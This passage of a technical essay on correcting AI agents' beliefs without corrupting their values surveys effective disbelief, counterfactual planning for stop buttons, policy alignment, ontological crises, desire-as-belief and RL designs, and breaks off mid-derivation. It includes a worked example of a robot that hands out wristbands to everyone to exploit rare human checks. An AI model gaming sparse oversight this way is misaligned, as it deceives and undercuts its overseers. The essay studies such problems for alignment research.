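$$R' = I_Z\, c + (1 - I_Z)\, R$$

where $I_Z$ is 1 if $Z$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is any constant. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R'] = P(Z)\, c + (1 - P(Z))\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid \text{not } Z]$$

If the policy can't affect $P(Z)$, it can affect only the final term, which is what an agent that considered $Z$ impossible would maximise.

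The method fails if the agent can influence $Z$. If it expects a reward of 1 when the coin lands tails, and $c$ is 5, it will try to make the coin land heads. If $c$ is −5, it will try to prevent heads. An agent that really thought heads impossible would do neither. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the agent knows how the world works and warn that if it doesn't, the designer must apply the method to the agent's own model of the world. An agent that wrongly thinks it can influence a coin may waste a lot of effort trying, so a designer still needs to know some of its beliefs.

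Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a robot whose job is to give wristbands to concert visitors aged 18 or over, and which later works at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot judges age correctly from looks two thirds of the time. It loses 1 unit of reward if it asks a visitor for identification. A human checks one visitor in a hundred at random, corrects any mistake with the wristband and fines the robot 1. At the bar, the robot gets 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks, for an expected reward of 0.99 per visitor. If it went by looks, it would get about 0.50.

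The designer can fix this by setting the robot's reward to zero whenever no human checks the visitor. The robot then acts as if a human checks everyone. Since the human would correct every wristband, extra ones no longer increase sales and only add fines. When a check is certain, going by looks is worth about 0.17 per visitor, giving everyone a wristband is worth 0, and always asking for identification is worth −0.5. The robot therefore goes by looks, while still correctly predicting that checks are rare. The method works here because the checks are random and the robot can't influence them.

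This approach doesn't require the designer to understand $R$, but the agent takes no precautions against the event. For example, a robot that gets a constant reward whenever there is a fire has no reason to keep an extinguisher, even though it can predict fires accurately.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gets a similar result by changing the model an agent plans with instead of its reward. The agent learns about the real world as usual, but it works out the best action in a model its designer has altered, then performs that action in the real world. Holtman's example is a dice game in which the altered model has a six on every side of one die. An agent planning with this model would bet on a six at any odds, even if its learned model gave the correct probability of one in six. Holtman uses the approach to design a stop button and a terminal through which people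 can improve the agent's reward function, without giving the agent an incentive to interfere.

A planning model can rule out an event even if the agent could influence that event in reality, so this approach avoids the main restriction on effective disbelief. But the agent then has one set of probabilities for predicting and another for planning. Asking the agent for a forecast wouldn't show which probabilities guide its actions, and correcting the learned model might not change the ones that do.

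### Human values with machine beliefs

Demski's main argument in *Policy Alignment* concerns a robot that learns a person's utility function perfectly and then pursues it using its own beliefs. He argues that such a robot can do things the person would reject. If the person's probability and utility functions are $P_H$ and $U_H$, and the robot's probability function is $P_R$, he compares two rules for choosing an action:

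$$\max_a \sum_s P_H(s \mid a_e)\, U_H(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_a \sum_s P_R(s \mid a_e)\, U_H(s)$$

Here $a_e$ means that the robot does $a$ when it has information $e$. Demski calls the rule that uses $P_H$ *policy alignment*, and the rule that uses $P_R$ is a form of *value learning*. Under policy alignment, the robot never has to separate the person's probabilities from their utilities, because mixing the two as in Jeffrey's theory doesn't change which actions the person prefers.

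Suppose a robot acting for A or B thinks the venture has a 50% chance of success. If it learned A's utilities, it would take the venture, and if it learned B's, it would take the sure payment. The robot can't tell from its client's choices which utilities to use. But suppose its estimate rests on evidence that the client hasn't seen, and that this evidence favours success by nine to one. If the robot applies the evidence to the client's own probabilities, it will take the venture for either client. Demski similarly says that a policy-aligned agent, although it uses human beliefs, will mostly act as if it has updated them on a lot of information.

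The two rules also differ when the disagreement isn't due to one side having evidence the other lacks. In one of Demski's cases, an AI thinks a plan will very likely have good consequences, people think it will very likely have bad ones, and there is no time to test who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, but a policy-aligned agent doesn't. Demski concedes that a good value learner might have set up safeguards against this, because people want a say in big decisions about their future.

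Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, disagreed with the argument, though he thought he had probably misunderstood it. He took Demski to be recommending that AI systems imitate people instead of learning what they want. A commenter who read the post the same way gave the example of an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them. The commenter argued that the AI should buy the ticket even though its owner would object. Demski replied that the owner will approve of a policy of buying in such cases if she thinks the AI's beliefs about lotteries are reliable, but won't want it to act on those beliefs if she has good reason to think they're unreliable.

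The disagreement is partly about what alignment means. The commenter would be satisfied with an AI that had the right utility function and true beliefs, even if it could never justify them. Demski thinks people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably want to shut it down. His position seems stronger when nobody has established that the AI is reliable, which is usually the case when someone is trying to correct it.

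In both A and B, only probabilities change with new information, and idealised utilities do not. An observer therefore can't use this difference to tell which agent they are dealing with, though the same commenter objected that it means probabilities and idealised utilities must really be different.

Others doubted that a policy-aligned AI could be much more useful than the person it serves. Demski answered that it could search through far more plans than she can and rely on any algorithm whose beliefs she trusts more than her own. One commenter objected that the person may value hearing the right answer but doesn't know which answer is right, so by her own beliefs any particular answer is probably useless. Letting the AI persuade her first raises another problem, because she would then judge its plans using beliefs it had influenced.

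Another commenter proposed a compromise: the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the person would approve. This would have avoided the problem in Demski's case of the disputed plan if there had been time to ask. Someone else worried that a policy is an even cruder target than a utility function, so an AI that optimised for it might depart further from what people really want.

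Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought that whether an AI should use its own probabilities or a person's depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want it to use his. Demski replied that an AI using Dai's probabilities would consider how philosophical arguments might change them, and might put a lot of effort into finding such arguments. But Demski said he didn't know whether a person's present probabilities contain anything that an AI should treat as fixed forever.

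## Values that depend on beliefs

Changing a system's beliefs can change what it values, even if it stores its probabilities and utilities separately. Someone who takes a drug to lower her blood pressure will stop wanting it when she learns that it doesn't work. The drug had *instrumental value* for her, because she wanted it for its effects. Her health has *final value* if she wants it for its own sake. Correcting a belief should change instrumental values and leave final values unchanged, but it isn't always clear which kind a system has, or whether it has values at all.

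The dog with the hot poker is an example. If it has learned that barking brings pain, barking has lost instrumental value, but the dog dislikes pain as much as before. One commenter under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* thought instead that the dog's brain had just weakened some connections. Otherwise, the commenter argued, the dog would have to remember the poker indefinitely and think of it whenever it had a reason to bark.

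These accounts differ on what would undo the change. Suppose the owner throws the poker away while the dog watches. If the dog has learned a fact about the poker, and understands that the poker is gone, it should start barking again. If its brain has only weakened some connections, it will stay quiet until new experience strengthens them. In the second case, correcting the dog's beliefs about pokers would not make it bark again, because its reluctance no longer depends on them.

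### When a new belief justifies a new preference

To judge a correction, we need to know how much an agent's preferences ought to change. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, shows how to separate out the part that beliefs play in Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey's desirabilities are averages over different possibilities, so they depend on probabilities. But a possible world, which is a complete specification of how everything is, can come about in only one way. Its desirability therefore doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Schwarz calls the desirabilities of worlds the agent's *basic values*. If $u(w)$ is the basic value of world $w$, then

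$$V(A) = \sum_w u(w)\, P(w \mid A)$$

Suppose a correction changes the agent's probabilities from $P$ to $P'$. If it leaves $u$ alone, the desirability of $A$ should become

$$V^*(A) = \sum_w u(w)\, P'(w \mid A)$$

If the desirability we actually find afterwards is $V'(A)$, the total change has two parts:

$$V'(A) - V(A) \;=\; \underbrace{V^*(A) - V(A)}_{\text{justified}} \;+\; \underbrace{V'(A) - V^*(A)}_{\text{side effect}}$$

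So a changed preference is a side effect only to the extent that the new belief doesn't justify it.

Take an agent that can send a parcel by air or by train. The train is worth 0 to it. The speed of a flight is worth 6, but heavy emissions would cost 10. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the flight will have heavy emissions, and the true figure is 20%. Here are three things that might happen when someone corrects this belief:

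| | Flight with heavy emissions | Flight with low emissions | Chance of heavy emissions | Flight overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −4 | 6 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Only the belief changes | −4 | 6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Emissions also come to matter less | 3.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Emissions also come to matter more | −34 | 6 | 0.2 | −2 |

In the second row, the agent switches from the train to the flight, and the whole change is justified. In the third row, 1.5 of the change is a side effect. In the last row, emissions matter four times as much to the agent as before, but it still prefers the train by exactly the same amount. A tester who looked only for changed preferences would miss this damage.

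A better test is to ask the agent, before and after the correction, to compare the train with a high-emission flight and then with a low-emission one. Both comparisons specify the flight's emissions, which are the subject of the correction, so the agent's answers should stay the same. This follows from Schwarz's formula, in which the desirability of $A$ after learning $B$ is the old desirability of "$A$ and $B$" if basic values are fixed.

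The tester should compare options with each other and not rely on the agent's rating of a single option, because the zero point may move when the agent's beliefs change. In Schwarz's example, two worlds are equally likely, one worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent learns that she is in the bad one. Jeffrey gave a desirability of zero to whatever is certain, so her rating of the bad world changes from −1 to 0, even though she values both worlds exactly as she did before.

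The question also has to mention everything relevant that the agent's new belief affects. Suppose someone takes 10 euros over 10 apples today and 10 apples over 10 euros tomorrow. She may have had the same ranking all along, with apples at the top if she received euros the day before and at the bottom if she didn't. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* points out that an economist might still say her preferences have changed. Correcting her belief about what she received yesterday could likewise change her choice between the same two prizes without changing her basic values.

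### Values about things that may not exist

Some beliefs are harder to separate from values because they supply the concepts in which the values are expressed. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. This raises the question of what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts.

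Wentworth models a person as an agent who maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most of the variables in this model are *latent*, meaning the person infers them rather than observing them directly. She sees a smiling face and infers that someone is happy, though the smile may be a grimace. Her utility depends on latent variables such as happiness, trees and other people. It can also depend on the lives of people she will never meet or think about. Since her choices don't affect those people, her behaviour can't show how much she values their happiness.

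The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the real world, if anything, these variables correspond to. An AI that used the person's own model would inherit her mistakes. If it used a better model, the things she cares about might not appear in it. Some variables are easier to match to the world than others. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably recognise the pattern. Wentworth doubts that there is a similar pattern for ghosts.

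Letting the AI rely on the person's estimates would also be a mistake. Suppose it shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. Some of them contain mass killings, but she notices the killings only where the news covers them. The AI may conclude that she prefers killings that the news doesn't cover.

The effect of correcting a false belief depends on whether a value presupposes that belief. Suppose a woman cares about the welfare of ghosts. If she wrongly thinks that the ghosts in her attic are miserable, correcting this changes her estimate of how well things are going but not her values. If she learns that there are no ghosts, her value no longer applies to anything. She might stop caring, or she might decide that she really cared about remembering the dead. The new belief alone doesn't justify either response over the other.

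### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in one ontology, and which later adopts a better one. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. De Blanc rejects the solution of defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't change with the model, because the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world.

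Instead, he uses a function $\phi$ to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. The agent can then give each new state the utility that the old utility function $U$ assigns to its translation. If a new state translates to several old ones with different probabilities, its utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for translations that let each model imitate the other. Let $T^x$ be the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another after action $x$, and $A$ the table of what the agent is likely to see in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, and $\psi$ translates from the old model back to the new one. Then the aim is

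$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1$$

and the same in the opposite direction. The first condition means that the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then adjusts both translations in small steps to reduce the total.

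De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The second and third columns below show the best translation his program found and how that translation changes the goal. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

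| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility, if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility, if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal still goes to the right end, which seems correct. The agent with the other goal now goes to the fourth cell. That is right if its programmers wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. In the old corridor both descriptions referred to the same cell, so the programmers never had to choose between them. After the belief about the corridor's length is corrected, they refer to different cells, and neither the old utility function nor the new model determines which description to keep.

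Even the best translation is rough. When the agent is in the second of the five cells and moving right, the new model predicts that it will reach the third cell. Translating to the old model and back instead gives a 28% chance of the third cell and a 72% chance of the fourth. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points and found several solutions that no small step could improve, so an agent's solution may depend on where the search begins. He describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and it covers only models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions. It also always produces an answer, because every new state has to translate to some mixture of old ones. It would therefore assign ghosts a level of happiness even in a model without ghosts.

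### Doing without a utility function over worlds

Abram Demski thinks part of the trouble comes from defining utility over complete physical descriptions of the universe. If the universe is made of quarks and an agent values beauty, its utility function has to contain a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he proposes instead using Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirabilities directly to propositions such as "the child is happy". Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience. The theory doesn't require complete worlds, so a discovery in physics doesn't remove the objects the agent's values are about.

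Demski also complains that people who define utility over worlds usually assume a program could compute it. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the days one at a time can never establish that the agent won't press the button. But the agent can still calculate its expected utility. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first, −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

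Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agrees in her review of the post that changing ontologies is a real problem, but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution. She says Demski would still have to explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their desirability. She also sees no need to give up utility functions. A utility function can be about people and other large objects, and the agent can treat physics as a more detailed account of how those objects behave. She imagines that the agent presses the button if and when a randomly chosen computer program halts. No algorithm can compute the probability that the program ever halts, so the agent can't compute its expected utility either.

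Demski replied that people switch between several ontologies. An economist and a hippie describe the same town in different terms, and someone who shares some of the values of both would have to do philosophical work to combine them, perhaps without ever finishing. Kosoy would model such a person as having preferences that change over time and have an AI learn how they change.

Kosoy seems right that Demski has described a framework and not yet a method, but Demski's approach handles the ghost example quite well. Schwarz's formula defines desirability only for propositions with a positive probability, so once the agent is certain that ghosts don't exist, it stops considering "the ghosts are happy" in its decisions. The approach doesn't help with the corridor example, because the agent still has to decide whether "I am in the third cell" meant two steps from the left or one step from the right.

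### Wanting as believing good

A more radical view is that wanting something is just believing it is good. If so, a developer correcting a belief would have no separate value to protect. David Lewis argued against a version of this view in *Desire as belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel. He was defending a position associated with David Hume, that our desires move us to act and we use beliefs only to work out how to satisfy them.

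Write $\mathring{A}$ for the proposition that $A$ is good, and suppose for simplicity that everything has a goodness of either 1 or 0. A compact version of the argument has three premises:

1. A rational agent desires $A$ exactly as much as she believes it to be good, so $V(A) = P(\mathring{A})$. This remains true however her evidence changes.
2. When she learns $E$, her new probabilities are her old ones conditional on $E$.
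3. Learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is. Philosophers call this *Invariance*, and Schwarz derives it from Jeffrey's theory on the assumption that basic values stay fixed.

Suppose she learns $A$. By the first two premises, the desirability of $A$ is now $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. By the third, it is still $P(\mathring{A})$. So

$$P(\mathring{A} \mid A) = P(\mathring{A})$$

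Whether $A$ is true can never be evidence about whether $A$ is good. This has to remain so whatever else the agent learns, but it does not.

Lewis's own discussion starts with a university department choosing between two candidates. Suppose a member of the department thinks there is a 50% chance that it will hire the first candidate and a 40% chance that hiring her would be good, and considers the two independent. He then learns that at least one of the two is true, which had a probability of 70%. His probability that hiring her would be good rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. But his probability that it would be good, given that the department hires her, is still 40%, because her being hired already makes the news true. According to the argument, the two probabilities should be equal. They stay equal only in trivial cases, such as when he was already certain of the news.

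Some critics reject Invariance because something we already know is no longer good or bad news. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2014 that a proposition's desirability should therefore fall to zero once we learn it. Schwarz answers that this only moves the zero point of the scale, as with the agent who learned that she was in the bad world. Moving it wouldn't rescue Lewis's target anyway, because if everything we learn gets a desirability of zero, the first premise implies that we must be certain that nothing we have learned is good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* offers a counterexample to the desire-as-belief thesis itself, but defends a related thesis about expected goodness.

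Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had proposed that thesis as one both sides could accept. On this thesis, a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. In the simple case, $V(A)$ then equals $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$, whereas in the thesis Lewis attacked it equals $P(\mathring{A})$. The member of the department then desires the appointment to degree 0.4 both before and after the news, so there is no contradiction.

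*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggests several ways out, including adopting causal decision theory. Schwarz's post helps explain why this might work. The causal value of an act depends on what it would bring about, and learning that you will do it can change that value, so Invariance fails. However, a similar condition still holds for supposing, rather than learning, that you do the act.

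Another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion is to make goodness depend on the agent's state of mind. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, call this the *indexicality loophole*. If "good" partly means something about my present attitudes, then "$A$ is good" can express a different proposition after I learn something, so Lewis's argument can't treat my confidence before and after as confidence in the same proposition. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, goes further than most critics and calls the argument unsound because one of its assumptions is false by principles Lewis himself accepted.

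Lewis's result therefore shows that wanting something isn't simply the same as believing it good, but the two could still be closely connected. On Broome's view, some of what we have been calling values could still be beliefs about goodness. Autumn, the donor who came to count success in alignment as 100 trillion lives, may have learned from moral arguments how good success would be. Her new grants would then be justified under the rule for side effects. We therefore have to decide whether beliefs about what is good count as beliefs or as basic values before we can apply the rule.

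### Learning one's own values from reward

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell defend a related view about people, that the brain treats feelings of reward as evidence about what it values and updates on them like any other evidence. They note that people say things like "I thought I wanted that, but it turned out to be pretty dull", as if they had been wrong about their own values.

Their example is eating escamoles, which are ant larvae. Someone tries them, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he learns what they are, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of them. Later he reflects that people are averse to putting insects in their mouths regardless of their values, so his disgust isn't strong evidence that he disvalues escamoles. Suppose he had initially put the chance that he disvalues them at 30% and the chance that he has this built-in aversion at an independent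 30%, and that either would be enough to cause disgust. After feeling disgusted, he should raise the chance that he disvalues them to about 59%. Once he is sure he has the aversion, he should lower it back to 30%. Learning a fact about his reflexes has changed what he thinks he values, and on this account the change is justified.

One objection is that he has learned about escamoles, not about himself. On this view, someone disappointed by an experience they expected to enjoy has learned what the experience is like, and a teenager who gives up an ideal has changed rather than discovered what he valued all along. Wentworth and Lorell partly accept this. They claim only that people reason *as if* they had values to discover, and leave open when such values exist. Wentworth compares these values to an apple in a computer-generated video. No real apple exists, but a viewer can still learn about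 the one on the screen. If half the screen turns blue, she will conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed.

A critic replied that without a real apple, nothing makes one interpretation correct. If an illness makes singing feel meaningless, a person could say that the illness is distorting his feelings, or that he values singing only when he is well. Both explanations fit everything he has ever felt. Wentworth answers that this is normal for latent variables. In the standard statistical model of a gas, even knowing every particle's speed leaves slight uncertainty about the temperature, yet temperature is still a useful concept. But the speeds determine the temperature almost exactly, whereas a lifetime of feelings may leave two people in wide disagreement about whether a pleasure is part of their values or a fault in the signal. If someone persuades the singer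 that his illness is to blame, his feelings alone can't show whether that has corrected a belief about his values or changed the values themselves.

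## How trained systems store knowledge of the world and goals

How an AI system stores its knowledge and goals depends partly on how engineers build and train it. Some designs use separate components for predictions and goals, so a developer can replace either one alone. Others train a single network on the combined result of the two, and a developer may then have no separate part to change.

### Planners with separate parts

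In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical reward that depends on what happens after it acts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical design for systems that plan. A transition model predicts the next state after an action, and a reward model predicts the reward for that transition. A planning algorithm uses both to compare possible actions.

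Suppose a robot carries coffee around an office and can take a short route or a long one. For each route, its transition model predicts how often the robot will deliver the coffee and how often it will spill some. Its reward model assigns 10 to a delivery and −4 to a spill.

| Route | Deliveries per trip | Spills per trip | Value if a spill costs 4 | Value if a spill costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
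| Short | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Long | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 6 |

The robot takes the short route. If its owner decides spills matter more and raises their penalty to 10, it switches to the long route without any new experience. If the owner instead repairs the floor on the short route, someone can correct the predicted number of spills without changing the reward model.

Some recent robots have no reward model. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in missing parts of a clip. The network predicts a compressed numerical description, or *representation*, of what the missing part shows, rather than its pixels. They then froze this network and trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of robot video, to predict how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. The robot video had no labels for the task,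 the reward or whether the robot had succeeded.

The goal comes in only when the robot starts to plan. A person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system looks for a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimises

$$\big\lVert\, \hat z(a_1, \dots, a_T) - z_{\text{goal}} \,\big\rVert_1$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted representation after those actions and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the representation of the picture. The robot performs the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. To move an object to a new place, it works through three pictures, which show the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in position. The method worked on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

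A developer can change this system's goal by replacing a picture, and can also find the cause of a mistake more easily. In one test, the correct movement was −0.1 along one axis, but the plan the model scored best moved only about −0.05. The picture was right, so the fault must have been in the predictions or in how the system measured distance from the goal.

That measure still mixes knowledge with goals. Assran and colleagues chose this kind of training partly because it lets the network ignore details it can't predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. If the network also ignores hairline cracks, a picture of an undamaged cup can't specify that the robot should avoid cracking it. Retraining the network on more video could therefore change the goal that the same picture specifies, much as de Blanc's agent had to reinterpret its goal after discovering a fifth cell in its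 corridor.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that predicting representations doesn't explicitly encourage a network to keep the information that a robot needs. They added two training objectives, which required the network to infer which action had caused a change and to match its representations to the robot's physical position and motion. Their system then succeeded in 98% of trials on a block-pushing task and 87% on a cube-moving task. Other researchers have kept the basic separation on a larger scale. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains the action predictor on much more data from several kinds of robot, and *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models that predict over increasingly long periods.

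### Forecasts multiplied by reward weights

Planning is slow because the system has to work through many possible futures before each action. Assran and colleagues' robot needed 16 seconds per action. A *value function* avoids this by storing the total future reward that the system expects from each action. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows how to store this total while keeping predictions separate from goals.

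They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as whether the robot delivers a coffee or spills one, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi \cdot w$. If $\gamma$ is the rate at which the system discounts later rewards, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_{t+1} \cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_{t+1}\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

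The weights don't vary over time, so they can come outside the expectation. The remaining term, $\psi^\pi$, is a forecast of how much of each feature the system will encounter. Barreto and colleagues call these forecasts *successor features*. For the coffee robot, the forecast for the short route is (0.9, 0.5) and the weights are (10, −4), which gives a value of 7. If the weight on spills changes from −4 to −10, the robot needs only one multiplication to find the new value.

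Barreto and colleagues note that when the reward or the environment changes, the system has to relearn only the affected part. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still describes the method as decoupling the environment's dynamics from the reward.

However, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that $\psi$ contains only beliefs and $w$ only values. Barreto and colleagues point out that the formula can represent any reward function, because one of the features could be the reward itself. In that case $w$ is 1 and $\psi$ is the whole value function, so a developer who replaced $w$ could only rescale the robot's goals. They also mention that a weight may represent how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is. If the coffee machine is empty half the time, someone could halve the weight on deliveries to account for this, and the weight would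 then contain a belief about the machine.

The forecasts also depend on the policy $\pi$, which the system learned while pursuing its old goals. To reduce this problem, Barreto and colleagues store forecasts for several policies and, in each state, choose the action with the highest predicted value under any of them, given the new weights. If the stored forecasts are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as the best of those policies, but it may still do much worse than one planned from scratch.

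### World models trained to predict reward

MuZero, a system built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, plans with a learned model but doesn't learn to predict what it will see. It turns an observation, such as a picture of a Go board, into a hidden state. Given that state and a possible move, a second function produces a new hidden state and a predicted reward. A third function predicts which moves will look good and how well the game will go. Training adjusts all three functions together so that these predictions match the results of later search and experience.

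MuZero's training does not require its hidden states to correspond to the real state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero had been given the rules. MuZero also set a record across 57 Atari video games.

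Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can be good enough. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, planning uses the quantity

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same answer for every combination. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart.

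Suppose a certain move in a board game always leads to a draw, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A model that wrongly predicts a win half the time and a loss the other half still gives the move its correct value of 0, so the error doesn't affect which move the program chooses. The developer then counts a loss as −3 to make the program avoid losing more strongly. The true value of the move is still 0, but the model now gives it −1, and the program may avoid a safe draw. The developer changed only the program's goals, but that change caused a false belief to affect its choices for the first time.

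Training on more goals leaves less room for such errors. With 10 states and 4 actions, a complete description of the transitions takes 360 independent numbers. Grimm and colleagues' results imply that requiring a model to be right for 5 independent value functions, under policies that together try every action, may still leave up to 200 of those numbers undetermined. With 10 such functions, only the true model meets the requirement.

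Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because a network of limited size that tries to predict everything may spend its capacity on details that don't affect any decision. They prove that fitting a model to observed transitions in the standard way can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could have represented one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the approach as a deliberate misspecification, in which the model stays correct about value even when it is wrong about what the agent will observe. This is reasonable if the goal will never change, but a poor choice for anyone who expects to correct the goal.

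In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards that the learned models predicted with the real ones. The models became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the training data. These errors do less harm in MuZero because its search favours moves to which its policy already gives a high probability, and the model predicts these moves best.

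After a change of goal, the best plans may be ones the old policy rarely tried, so the model is likely to be least accurate about the plans the corrected system most needs to evaluate. The hidden states may also omit information the new goal depends on. If no one penalised the coffee robot for spills during training, that training would not have pushed a MuZero-style version of it to represent them. A developer couldn't then add a penalty for spills without also teaching the model to predict them.

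### Storing only the total

A *model-free* value function stores neither forecasts nor reward weights. The coffee robot would store only 7 for the short route and 6.6 for the long one. The same 7 could come from a forecast of 0.5 spills with a penalty of 4 each or 0.2 spills with a penalty of 10 each. To change either the forecast or the weight, the developer has to let the robot try the routes again, or retrain it, until the totals change.

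*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* compares the designs in simulations of the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. In one test, the experimenters repeatedly put an agent that already knows the maze directly on a new reward, so it never walks there from anywhere else. In another, they put it next to a new barrier in a familiar corridor. Both tests measure whether the agent chooses the right route the first time it returns to the start. In a third test, an agent that has learned to walk to one reward then finds a larger one in a corner off its usual route.

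| What the agent stores | New reward | New barrier | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total values only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learned long-run forecasts and reward weights | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| One-step predictions, its own habits and reward weights | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| One-step predictions and rewards, with full planning | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

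An agent with long-run forecasts fails at the barrier because each forecast covers a whole journey. Learning that one corridor is closed corrects the forecast for the spot next to the barrier, but not the forecasts for places further back. The agent in the third row can recompute them all, but it assumes it will keep behaving as before. It therefore predicts it will never reach the corner, so the larger reward there doesn't affect its plans.

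The paper also describes a remedy, in which the agent replays past experiences between decisions and updates its forecasts for the behaviour that is now best. A correction may therefore work only after the agent has replayed enough experiences. Someone who tests the agent too soon could conclude that the correction had failed.

The way a network is trained doesn't fully determine what it stores. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained without any explicit world model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read where it was going to push the boxes from its internal activity, and could make it follow a different plan by altering that activity. So even model-free training can produce something like a planner, though it isn't guaranteed to.

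### Language models and the reference model

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first. Many then train it further to produce answers that score well on a reward function, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The original is called the *reference model*. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability it gives to an answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward, the new model $\pi$ should maximise

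$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $\pi$, define

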